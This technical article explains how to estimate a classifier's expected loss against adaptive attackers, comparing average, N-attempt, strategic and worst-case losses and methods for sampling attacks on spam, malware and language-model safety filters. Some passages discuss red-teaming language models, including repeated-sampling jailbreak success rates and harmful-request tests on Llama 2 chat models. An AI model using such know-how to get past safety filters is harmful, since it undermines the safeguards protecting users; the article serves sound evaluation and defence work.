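# Estimating a Classifier's Expected Loss Against Adaptive Attackers by Sampling Attacks and Stopping Early

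## The classifier, the attacker and the loss to be estimated

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter marks an email as spam or legitimate, a malware detector marks a file as harmful or harmless, and a language model's safety filter marks a request as one to answer or refuse. All three face attackers who alter their inputs to get the wrong label. Spammers misspell the words that give spam away, and malware authors pad their programs with code that never runs. These attackers are adaptive, meaning that what they send depends on what the classifier lets through.

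The standard way to test a classifier is to hold back some labelled data, run the classifier on it and count the mistakes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, explained why this fails against an adaptive attacker. The count predicts future mistakes only if future data follow the same distribution as the held-back data, and an attacker who reacts to the classifier changes that distribution. They proposed a what-if analysis instead, in which the evaluator specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, simulates the resulting attacks and measures the damage.

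There are usually too many possible attacks to simulate them all, but the evaluator can draw some at random, estimate the damage from those, and stop once the estimate is accurate enough for the decision at hand. The evaluator must first decide how to define the damage being estimated. There are at least four possible definitions, and their values for the same classifier can differ by a factor of fifty.

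### Evasion, the attack space and the evasion rate

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $f(x)$ the label the classifier gives. The 0–1 loss is 1 if $f(x) \neq y$ and 0 otherwise. Its expectation, written $E$, is the average over all possible inputs, each weighted by its probability. This average is the probability of a mistake, so an expected loss of 0.02 means two mistakes per hundred inputs in the long run.

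An attack $a$ is a single alteration that turns $x$ into $a(x)$. The attack space $A(x)$ is the set of all alterations that the evaluator allows the attacker. An attack is an evasion if the classifier gives $a(x)$ the wrong label and $a(x)$ still serves the attacker's purpose. The second condition excludes cases such as an email that may get past the filter but is too garbled to sell anything. The value of $V(x,a)$ is 1 if the attack is an evasion and 0 otherwise. In practice, a judge, which can be a person or an automated system, decides whether each attack is an evasion. Real judges make errors, but the definitions take $V$ to be the true answer.

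Suppose a filter receives malicious messages of 20 words each, and the sender can write each word in any of 5 forms (the plain spelling, a misspelling, a synonym and so on) without spoiling the message. Each message then has $5^{20}$ variants, about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$. A machine that tested a million variants a second would need three years to test them all. This example leaves out the separate loss from false alarms on harmless mail.

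Cleverer ways of enumerating attacks can still be slow. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, timed an algorithm that detects every successful evasion by testing only a small set of representative attacks. On census data, each step up in the attacker's budget roughly tripled the running time, and at a budget of 100 the algorithm needed more than 12 hours. They instead translated the classifier and the attacker into a program and analysed it, which gives an upper limit on the damage without trying any attacks. This method relies on being able to inspect the decision tree, so an evaluator who can only submit inputs and read the labels has to choose some attacks and try them.

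An evaluator who chooses attacks at random, with known probabilities, can use the attacks tried to learn about those not tried. The attack sampler is the procedure that draws the attacks. The evasion rate of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$ or $\theta$ for short, is the probability that one attack drawn by the sampler on $x$ is an evasion. When the sampler gives every variant the same chance, $\theta$ is the fraction of variants that evade.

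In the example, half the messages have $\theta=0$, 40% have $\theta=0.001$ and 10% have $\theta=0.1$. Even at an evasion rate of 0.001, the filter would let through about 95 billion variants of the message.

The evaluator does not know these rates and has to estimate them from a finite number of draws, so an estimate can be too high or too low by chance. It should therefore come with a confidence bound, a limit computed from the sample so that the true value falls within it with a stated probability. This guarantee assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. Suppose the evaluator draws 299 attacks on one message and none is an evasion. If $\theta$ were 0.01 or higher, the probability of this result would be less than 5%, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. The evaluator can then report 0.01 as a 95% upper bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives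 299 for a harm rate of one percent. The 95% is a property of the procedure, meaning that out of many evaluations run this way, at most 5% would report an upper bound below the true rate. A message with $\theta=0.001$ would produce no evasions in 299 draws about three times in four, and the bound of 0.01 would be correct because it is above the true rate.

### Four losses

Researchers who red-team language models, which means testing them by trying to make them misbehave, usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The new method drew 392 responses for every harmful request and in effect counted the request as a success if any of them complied. The established method drew only one response per request. If each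 response has a 0.01 chance of complying, at least one of 392 will comply with probability 0.98, so the two scores could differ greatly even if the attacks were equally good. Confidence intervals would not have fixed this, because both scores may have been accurate estimates of different quantities.

The table gives the four things that an evaluator of a classifier might mean, with their values for the message filter.

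| Loss | Definition | Message filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average-attack loss | $E[\theta]$ | 0.0104 |
| N-attempt loss | $E[1-(1-\theta)^N]$ | 0.14 for $N=100$; 0.35 for $N=1{,}000$ |
| Strategic loss | $E[p(x,s^*)]$, where the plan $s^*$ maximises $g\,p(x,s)-c(x,s)$ | 0.10 |
| Worst-case loss | $E[\max_{a \in A(x)} V(x,a)]$ | 0.5 |

In the average-attack loss, each message receives one attack from the sampler. The three groups together contribute $0.5 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0104$, about 96% of which comes from the weakest tenth of the messages.

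The N-attempt loss applies to an attacker who makes $N$ independent draws on each message and needs only one success. All $N$ fail with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-\theta)^N$. With 100 attempts, the messages at $\theta=0.1$ are practically certain to get through and contribute 0.10 to the loss. Those at $\theta=0.001$ get through 9.5% of the time and contribute another 0.04. With 1,000 attempts, the messages at $\theta=0.001$ get through 63% of the time and account for most of the loss, even though they contribute little to the average.

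Strategic loss assumes that the attacker picks the plan with the largest expected profit. An evasion is worth $g$ to the attacker, and a plan $s$, which may be to do nothing, leads to an evasion with probability $p(x,s)$ and has expected cost $c(x,s)$. Suppose an evasion is worth 1, each attempt costs 0.01, and the attacker knows $\theta$ for the message but not which variants evade. At $\theta=0.001$, an attempt earns 0.001 on average, which is less than its cost, so the attacker doesn't send those messages. At $\theta=0.1$, an attempt earns ten times its cost on average. A failure doesn't change the expected profit of the next attempt, so the attacker keeps trying until a variant evades, which takes ten attempts on average. Every message in the weakest group eventually evades, no other message does, and the loss is 0.10.

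More generally, an attacker of this kind attacks exactly those messages whose evasion rate $\theta$ exceeds the ratio of cost to gain, so the strategic loss is the probability that $\theta$ is above that ratio. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) has the same expression in a proposal for a training goal between the average case and the worst case, which counts an input as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations cause a mistake. The ratio of cost to gain offers one way to choose $\rho$, which is otherwise a matter of taste.

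The worst-case loss is the loss when each message meets the most damaging attack in its attack space, however hard that attack is to find. For a filter that always gives the same text the same label, a message's maximum loss is 1 if any variant evades the filter and 0 otherwise. Half the messages have at least one such variant, so the worst-case loss is 0.5. For a single input, *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) distinguishes average-case robustness, which is the probability of a correct label under random noise, from adversarial robustness, which concerns only whether that probability is less than one.

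### Which losses are ordered

For one message and a filter that always answers the same text in the same way,

$$\theta \;\le\; 1-(1-\theta)^N \;\le\; \max_{a \in A(x)} V(x,a).$$

The first inequality holds because giving the attacker $N$ attempts instead of one cannot lower the chance of evading the classifier. The second holds because if the middle term is above zero, some variant evades, which makes the right-hand side 1. Both inequalities hold for every message, so they also hold on average over messages. The average-attack loss is therefore never larger than the N-attempt loss, which is never larger than the worst-case loss.

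As $N$ grows, the N-attempt loss rises towards the share of messages with $\theta>0$. In the example it reaches 0.49998 at 10,000 attempts. This limit equals the worst-case loss only if the sampler gives every evading variant a nonzero probability, and even then convergence can be too slow to be useful. If each message in the safe half had a single evading variant among its $5^{20}$, the worst-case loss would double to 1. The average-attack loss would rise by only about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ and the 1,000-attempt loss by about $5 \times 10^{-12}$, both too small to detect with any feasible sample.

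The ordering can fail when the classifier's output is random. A language model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and comply with the identical request a minute later, so $V$ is a probability. If every attack succeeds half the time, the best single attack gives a worst-case loss of 0.5, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.999. To restore the inequality, the evaluator has to take the maximum over sequences of $N$ attacks.

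The average-attack loss alone also doesn't determine the N-attempt loss, which depends on how vulnerability is distributed across inputs. If all the messages had the same evasion rate of 0.0104, the average would be unchanged, but 100 attempts would succeed 65% of the time instead of 14%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested two Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful requests. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per try becomes a large one over 49 tries.

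Strategic loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, since an attacker cannot profit from an evasion that does not exist. Otherwise, its rank among the losses depends on the attacker's cost per attempt, even when the filter stays the same. At a cost of 0.01, it is between the average-attack loss and the 100-attempt loss. If the cost rises above 0.1, nobody attacks, so the strategic loss is zero, below the average-attack loss. If the cost falls to just under 0.001, the middle group becomes worth attacking and the strategic loss jumps from 0.10 to 0.5.

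The strategic loss depends on what the attacker knows as much as on the cost of an attempt. If the cost stays at 0.01 and the attacker knows which variants evade, one attempt is enough for any message with an evading variant. Every such message is then worth sending, and the strategic loss equals the worst case of 0.5. If the attacker instead knows only the proportions of the three groups and cannot tell which group a message belongs to, the first attempt has a 0.0104 chance of success, barely more than its cost. After a failure, the message is less likely to be one of the weak ones, so the chance on the second attempt drops to 0.0095, which is less than the cost. The attacker therefore makes only one attempt per message, and the strategic loss equals the average-attack loss.

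### How evaluation under attack developed

The idea of measuring a classifier by what a self-interested attacker would do to it goes back to Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), who treated spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. The spammer gains when an email gets through, but each change made to the email reduces that gain. The spammer looks for the change that fools the filter with the smallest reduction, and makes it only if some gain is left. Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a score for each word, so they could compute that change to any desired precision.

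They set the spammer's gain at 20, less 1 for each changed word, and ran the game on a collection with 481 spam emails. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of them. When the spammer could add words, it missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408, a strategic loss of about 0.85. This last case is close to the message-filter example.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes, and it missed only 93 emails when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. But Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) pointed out in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* that the spammer in that experiment was still optimising against the old filter. So 164 out of 481 is the new filter's loss against opponents who have not yet adapted to it, not its strategic loss. In *Adversarial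 Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer it.

By the time Biggio and colleagues turned such exercises into a general procedure that specifies what the attacker knows, one exercise had already given a misleading result. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. The most aggressive strategy they could think of succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinear form made it inherently hard to evade. They then joined Biggio, Roli and others in building an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest. In later work, Šrndić and Laskov used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were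 vulnerable after all. The 0.025% figure was accurate for one way of producing attacks, but it was a very poor guide to the worst case.

Calzavara and colleagues define "loss under attack", an idea they credit to Madry and others (2018), as the highest loss an attacker could cause on a test set by altering the inputs in any way open to it. For the error rate, the inputs do not interact, so the maximum comes from taking the worst variant of each input, and the result is the test-set version of $E[\max V]$. A decision tree that predicts wine quality had an ordinary error rate of 0.24. Its error rate under attack was 0.30 for an attacker with a budget of 20 and 0.38 for a budget of 60. A larger attack space can only raise the worst-case loss, so the number means little unless the evaluator also reports what the attacker was free to do.

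### When an evaluator wants each one

A few rare perturbations can dominate a worst-case measure, and the case for using averages starts there. Robey and colleagues argue that this makes worst-case training too conservative, because it sacrifices accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against very unlikely events. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) likewise suggests that an adversary who searches exhaustively for the worst perturbation may be too strong and unnatural in high dimension, and substitutes a "lazy" one who draws perturbations from a probability distribution. Both works are about training, where protecting against rare attacks reduces accuracy. Evaluation doesn't reduce accuracy, so only part of the argument applies to it, namely that a worst-case loss gives full weight to an evasion that attackers may never find.

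Whether anybody finds a rare evasion depends on how attackers search and what they do afterwards. The average-attack loss suits senders who use a bulk tool to scramble each message once, provided the sampler scrambles messages in the same way. It also takes the least computation to estimate of the four losses, and is a reasonable choice for comparing two versions of a filter under the same sampler. It is a poor choice when attackers try again, or when one of them finds a variant that works and shares it. An evasion with probability $10^{-14}$ is no longer rare once somebody has posted it on a forum. The worst-case loss is more suitable in that situation, and when a single success does irreversible damage.

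The N-attempt loss fits a system whose operator can limit the number of attempts, for instance by closing an account after a certain number of blocked messages. In the example, reducing the limit from 1,000 attempts to 100 lowers the loss from 0.35 to 0.14, and reducing it to 10 lowers the loss to 0.07, without changing the filter. The formula assumes that attempts are independent draws, so an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than it predicts. An estimate of the average is not enough to estimate this loss, which also depends on the spread of $\theta$.

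For attackers who run a business, strategic loss is probably the most realistic of the four. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of malware that sends spam from a hijacked computer, where a detector raises an alarm above a certain number of emails per day. The malware's owner could be sure of evading the detector by sending almost nothing, but would then make no profit. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues therefore consider the approach that minimises the worst-case error "too pessimistic in some cases". In their model, that approach is the special case in which the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. Their own measure differs from strategic loss as defined here because the defender also adjusts the classifier in response to the attacker.

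The weakness of strategic loss is that it requires a lot of information. The evaluator needs figures for the attacker's gains, costs and knowledge, and has to simulate the choices that follow from them. Even a small error in the cost can change the result sharply, as with the message filter, where it moves the loss from 0.10 to 0.5. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis with different penalties, which at least reveals these jumps. An evaluator who finds one near the best guess of the cost would do well to report both values.

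Random sampling can estimate three of the four losses. It estimates the average-attack loss directly, the N-attempt loss given enough draws per message, and the strategic loss once the evaluator has a model of the attacker. For the worst-case loss, a single evasion shows that a message is vulnerable, but 299 failures, or even 299 million, do not show whether one of the remaining variants would have worked.

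## Where the sampled attacks come from

Suppose a simple keyword filter blocks a 20-word message unless the sender has altered all three of its trigger words. As before, each word has five forms, one plain and four altered. A sampler that chooses uniformly among the forms alters each word with probability 0.8, so the message's evasion rate is $0.8^3 = 0.512$. A sampler that imitates a cautious spammer and alters each word with probability 0.1 gives a rate of $0.1^3 = 0.001$. A sampler that imitates a spammer who knows the trigger words gives a rate of 1. The filter, the message and the attack space are the same in all three cases.

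An estimated loss depends on both the classifier and the source of the attacks, so drawing more attacks from one source makes the estimate more accurate only for that source. Evaluators mostly get attacks from random transformations, simulations of self-interested attackers, automated search or human testers.

### Random transformations

The simplest sampler alters the input at random. If the input is a program, the alterations must keep it working, because malware that crashes does not count as an evasion. In *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019) used an open-source tool called metame, which replaces some of a program's machine instructions with different ones that do the same thing. They trained a naive Bayes detector on unaltered programs and tested it on malware altered with metame. Over 1,000 repetitions, its accuracy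 fell by about 31% on average.

The tool doesn't use the detector, so its output represents attackers who run it once without checking whether the result evades detection. Running it again on its own output does not produce a fresh draw. When Redondo and Ríos Insua applied it 100 times in a row to one file, the counts of some instructions almost stopped changing after 13 rounds, while others kept changing to the end. An evaluator has to decide how many rounds make up one attack and start each new draw from the original file.

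Random transformations take little compute to generate, but few attackers choose at random. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, simulated an attacker who could change one of 76 features of a malware file and chose the change that benefited them most. An undefended classifier labelled 52% of the attacked files correctly. A defence that assumed the original was equally likely to be any file one feature away also scored 52%, no better than no defence. A defence that modelled the attacker's aims scored 66%, close to the 68% that the classifier reached without any attack. The comparison favours the defence that modelled the attacker, because Gallego and colleagues centred its assumptions on the true attacker.

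### Simulated attackers

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for making decisions against an opponent whose aims and beliefs are uncertain. It assumes that the opponent does whatever seems best to them, and it describes the unknown aims and beliefs with probability distributions. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) applied it to spam filtering in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*.

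Suppose a spammer has an email $x$ and is considering an attack $a$ from the attack space $A(x)$, where leaving the email unchanged also counts as an option. Let $q(a)$ be the probability, in the spammer's opinion, that the filter will block the result. Let $u_b(a)$ be the spammer's utility if the filter blocks it and $u_e(a)$ the utility if it gets through, both after subtracting the cost of the change. The expected utility of the attack is

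$$\psi(a) = q(a)\,u_b(a) + \bigl(1-q(a)\bigr)\,u_e(a),$$

and the spammer picks the attack for which this is largest. The evaluator doesn't know $q$, $u_b$ or $u_e$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a set of utilities and beliefs from the distributions that describe the evaluator's uncertainty about the spammer.
2. Find the attack $a_k^*$ that maximises $\psi$ for this draw.
3. Repeat until there are $K$ independent draws.
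4. Run the classifier on the $K$ altered emails and average the loss.

The share of draws in which a given attack comes out best estimates its probability, and the average of $V$ over the draws estimates the loss on this email:

$$\hat p(a \mid x) = \frac{\#\{k : a_k^* = a\}}{K}, \qquad \hat\theta(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V(x, a_k^*).$$

Naveiro and colleagues use only the left-hand formula. With the estimated probabilities, they build a better filter, which considers every email that a spammer could have turned into the one received. The right-hand formula goes a step further and uses the same draws to sample attacks. The evasion rate $\theta(x)$ is then the probability that a randomly drawn spammer's best attack evades the filter, and averaging it over emails gives the expected loss.

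Utilities are easier to specify than beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues draw the spammer's gains from gamma distributions, which an evaluator can set with a best guess and a variance for its uncertainty. They also draw a cost for each change and a parameter for the spammer's appetite for risk. Beliefs are harder because the spammer's opinion of the filter depends on what the spammer thinks the filter's designer expects, which depends on what the designer thinks the spammer will do, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by taking the probability the classifier would assign to the email being spam and drawing the spammer's belief from a beta distribution around that value. A wider distribution means the evaluator is less sure of what the spammer knows.

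Their experiment used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails of which 1,813 are spam, and recorded only which of 54 words each email contained. The spammer could add at most one word. In the simulation, the spammer lost about 5 units when an email was blocked, gained about 5 when one was delivered, and lost between 0.4 and 0.6 for adding a word. They set $K$ to 1,000. They attacked the test emails with a single spammer whose gains and losses were at the centre of their distributions and who knew the probabilities the filter would assign.

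*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on the same data, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 19% of the spam without an attack and 50% when the spammer could add one word. The filter built with adversarial risk analysis missed 17.7% under attack and labelled 91.9% of all emails correctly, against 76.1% for the ordinary filter. When the spammer could add two words, the ordinary filter missed 60% of the spam in Spambase and all of it in two other collections.

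The 50% figure is an average over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The standard deviation across divisions was 25 percentage points, so an evaluator who tried only one could have been badly misled. The figure is also the loss against one particular spammer. To estimate the expected loss over the distribution of spammers, an evaluator would have to run attacks from many different spammers on the test emails.

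The message filter from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Its strategic loss drops from 0.5 to 0.10 when the cost of an attempt passes 0.001, and to zero when it passes 0.1. Suppose the evaluator thinks the cost is between 0.0001 and 1, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The expected loss is then $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.175$. Testing only a spammer from the middle of that range, with a cost of 0.01, would have given 0.10.

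### The Stackelberg model and the evasion oracle

Adversarial risk analysis grew out of dissatisfaction with game theory, whose models usually assume that each side knows what the other wants. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other observes it before responding. Applied to classification, the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker then picks the best attack against it. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a well-known version by Brückner and Scheffer, in which the attacker knows the classifier and the defender knows the attacker's costs and options. They consider this unrealistic in security, where both sides hide what they can, and say that almost no one, except perhaps insiders, has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They allow that assuming such knowledge can be useful when the attacker moves second and has time to study the system.

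Evaluating a fixed classifier is easier than designing one in a Stackelberg game, because the evaluator has to find the attacker's response to only that classifier, while the designer has to find it for every classifier under consideration. Adversarial risk analysis produces a spread of attacks for each input because the evaluator doesn't know the attacker's utilities and beliefs. If the evaluator knew them, each input would have one best attack (ties aside), and the evaluator would need to sample only the inputs.

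A compromise is to assume a short list of attacker types, each with known utilities and a probability. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) model fraudsters and spammers this way in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*. An evaluator can turn their model into a sampler by drawing a type and computing its best attack. Roussillon and Loiseau mostly use a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, because they think it is more suitable when the attacker cannot observe the defender's strategy perfectly. In their equilibrium the defender randomises between classifiers, so even an attacker who knows the strategy cannot be sure which classifier the defender will use.

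Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, model the attacker's behaviour as a function they call an oracle. Given the classifier's parameters $w$ and a malicious input $x$, the oracle $O(w,x)$ returns the altered input that the attacker would send. Their adversarial risk counts the classifier's errors on unaltered harmless inputs and on malicious inputs after the oracle has altered them. They treat each malicious input as a separate attacker, and assume that this attacker would send the original input if there were no classifier.

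Moving away from that ideal has an evasion cost $c(x',x)$, which Li and Vorobeychik use in two models of the attacker. In one, the attacker looks for the cheapest change that evades, and sends the original if even the cheapest exceeds a budget. In the other, the attacker minimises

$$\min\{0,\,h(x')\} + c(x',x),$$

where $h$ is the classifier's score and a negative score means that the classifier labels the input harmless. This attacker makes a change only if it pushes the score below zero by more than the change costs, and will go well past the boundary if looking more harmless is worth the extra cost. The budget attacker has no reason to go further than the boundary.

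The cost function can matter as much as the classifier. Most earlier work used the distance between the features of the original and modified messages. If the features record which words are present, replacing a word with a synonym changes two features, so its cost is twice that of deleting the word, even though the deletion may do more harm to the message. Li and Vorobeychik introduced a cost function that accounts for such substitutions. When attackers could substitute respelled words, the error rates of four kinds of classifier rose sharply, and they rose further as more respellings became available.

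### Automated search

A spammer who can add only one of 54 words has at most 55 options, and a simulation can try them all. If the spammer can add or remove any of the 54 words, there are $2^{54}$ options, about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$. Li and Vorobeychik note that finding the evasion that takes the least effort is NP-hard even for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, so no known method is fast in every case. Evaluators therefore use searches that look for a good attack but may not find the best one.

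Li and Vorobeychik's search picks a feature at random, changes it if that improves the attacker's objective, and repeats until the improvements become negligible. If the result doesn't evade the classifier, the attacker sends the original input. The search can get stuck at a point where no single change helps but a combination would, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. A few restarts were usually enough in their experiments, though they warn that convergence can be exponentially slow in general.

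A search of this kind gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If $\hat a(x)$ is the attack the search found for input $x$, then $V(x,\hat a(x)) \le \max_a V(x,a)$, and the inequality still holds after averaging over inputs. Suppose a search finds attacks that evade the filter on 40 of 100 sampled messages. At least 40 of the 100 are vulnerable, but the others may be too. A 95% lower confidence bound on the loss the search causes is therefore also a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss, while an upper confidence bound on that loss holds only for attackers who search in the same way. The 0.025% success rate in the early test of a PDF malware detector was such a lower bound.

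Restarts can tighten the bound. If an input has an evasion and each run finds one with probability 0.3, ten independent runs all miss it with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03. But the evaluator doesn't know the probability that a run succeeds. When every run on an input has failed, that probability could be 0.001, or zero if the search never makes the kind of change that would work.

The steps within a run also depend on each other, because each one starts from the result of the last. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 runs of 200 steps each. In 15 of the runs, the search starts near a weak spot and every variant it tries evades the filter. In the other 35, it starts somewhere else and the filter blocks every variant. The evaluator has tried 10,000 variants, and 30% of them evaded the filter. If these were 10,000 independent draws, the standard error of the 30% would be about 0.5 percentage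 points. But only the 50 runs are independent, so the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points.

The independent draw is therefore the whole run. Gallego and colleagues build a sampler for image classifiers this way. For each attack, they draw a random number of steps and a random step size, follow the gradient of the classifier's score with random noise added at every step, and keep only the end point. If an evaluator runs a search with ten restarts and keeps the best result, all ten count as one draw. If the search reuses what worked on one message when attacking the next, the runs are dependent as well, and the independent unit is the whole campaign, from a fresh start to the last message. The step limit belongs in the reported results because a search with 200 steps represents a different attacker from one with 20,000.

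### Human testers

People think of tricks that no search program contains, and only their attacks are direct evidence of how people attack. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) compared human and automated attacks on spam filters, using data from an experiment by Ke and others in which participants tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The participants were much less successful than automated search, and Li and colleagues concluded that automated attacks probably overstate the risk considerably in many settings. The same search can therefore understate the worst-case loss and overstate the loss from real attackers. This evidence is limited, because the experiment used only ten emails and the participants did not make their living from spam.

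An estimate from human testers applies to people with similar skill, time and motivation. The evaluator can't write down the probability that a tester will try a particular attack, and recruiting more testers is expensive. Testers learn as they go, so the independent unit is usually the tester rather than the attack. Ke and others also used machine learning to fit a model of how their participants behaved, and Li and colleagues used this model as an oracle. Such a model can easily produce any number of attacks, but sampling more of them doesn't correct its errors about how people behave.

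### When the classifier changes

Suppose the designer of the keyword filter adds the common misspellings of its trigger words. A spammer who had relied on misspellings now fails every time, so an evaluator who tests the new filter on the old attacks reports a loss of zero. But the spammer can look at the new filter and switch to synonyms, which brings the loss back to 1.

In Li and Vorobeychik's notation, the attack $O(w,x)$ depends on the classifier $w$, so a new classifier needs a new sample of attacks. Their method for making classifiers more robust trains a classifier, computes the attackers' responses, adds these to the training data and trains again, until the oracle returns only attacks that are already in the data. This took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. It would have stopped after the second round if attackers had kept to their original attacks.

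An evaluator can test the old and new filters on the same randomly transformed messages, because the sampler doesn't depend on the classifier. Only the labels have to be recomputed. With simulated attackers, the evaluator can keep the sampled gains and costs, but has to sample new beliefs, which depend on the filter, and recompute the best attacks. Search programs and human testers have to look for attacks again from scratch.

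### How much the guesses about the attacker matter

Nobody can look up a spammer's costs, let alone the spammer's beliefs about a filter, so the sampled spammers are invented. A critic can fairly ask why anyone should trust a loss averaged over them.

Other samplers also involve assumptions about attackers, even when the evaluator doesn't state them. Giving every variant the same probability means assuming that attackers don't care which one they send. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024), which concerns messages hidden inside other data, borrows a model from behavioural game theory that covers both this case and the perfectly rational attacker. In its usual form, the attacker chooses attack $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\psi(a)}$. At $\eta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\eta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best attack approaches 1. Suppose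 that one variant in 1,000 evades, and that it has an expected utility of 1 to the attacker while the others have none. The attacker chooses it with probability 0.001 at $\eta=0$, 0.13 at $\eta=5$ and 0.96 at $\eta=10$. An evaluator who uses a uniform sampler is assuming $\eta=0$, which is probably a bad guess for an attacker with money at stake.

The evaluator can vary the guesses and report how the expected loss changes. In the message filter, the expected loss was 0.175 when the cost of an attempt was between 0.0001 and 1. It rises to 0.30 if the whole range is ten times lower, and falls to 0.05 if the range is ten times higher. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) similarly varies the attacker's strength by multiplying it by a factor, where 0 means no attack, 1 means the assumed attacker, and higher values mean stronger attackers. A plot of an upper bound on the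 risk against this factor shows how strong an attacker can be before the risk passes a given limit, and whether the risk jumps at some point. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* suggests taking the highest risk over a set of plausible attackers, which suits evaluators who don't want to assign probabilities to them.

Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter against spammers whose beliefs differed from the assumed ones by varying amounts. Its accuracy stayed above 0.87, while a filter that assumed exact knowledge of those beliefs did worse as the differences grew. When the spammer behaved almost exactly as assumed, allowing for a lot of uncertainty made the filter slightly worse. An estimate of loss could be more sensitive to wrong assumptions than accuracy was in these tests, as the message filter shows.

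Varying the guesses only covers attackers the evaluator has thought of, but it does show whether the guesses affect the decision. If the operator of the message filter can accept a loss of up to 0.4, all three cost ranges lead to the same decision. If the limit is 0.2, the decision depends on what spammers pay per attempt, and the evaluator would learn more from finding out that amount than from drawing another million attacks.

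## Plain random sampling: sample size, accuracy and the division of the budget

The simplest way to estimate the average-attack loss is to pick $n$ inputs at random, draw one attack on each from the sampler, and count the evasions. Let $V_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th attack is an evasion and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the share of attacks that evade,

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i .$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that it replaces an average over all possible cases with an average over randomly chosen ones. Over many repeated evaluations, the estimates average out to the true loss $L$. Any single evaluation misses by some amount, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error,

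$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{L(1-L)}{n}} .$$

The message filter has an average-attack loss of 0.0104. With 1,000 draws the standard error is 0.0032, so an evaluator could easily report 0.007 or 0.014. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. Sampling is feasible because the formula doesn't include the size of the attack space, so 1,000 draws give the same accuracy whether each message has 50 variants or $5^{20}$.

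### From an estimate to a guarantee

The standard error depends on $L$, which the evaluator doesn't know. Hoeffding's inequality gets around this with a limit that holds for every value of $L$:

$$P\bigl(|\hat L - L| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For an accuracy of $\pm 0.01$ with 95% confidence, $t=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the evaluator needs 18,445 draws. This number doesn't depend on $L$, so the evaluator can compute it before seeing the classifier, but it is usually larger than necessary. A calculation from the standard error, which treats the misses as normally distributed, gives 9,604 draws if $L$ is 0.5 and about 400 if $L$ is 0.0104.

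Once the results are in, the exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson makes better use of them. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ attacks were evasions. The upper limit $L_U$ is the loss at which $k$ or fewer evasions would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit $L_D$ is the loss at which $k$ or more would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}L_U^{\,i}(1-L_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L_D^{\,i}(1-L_D)^{n-i}=0.025 .$$

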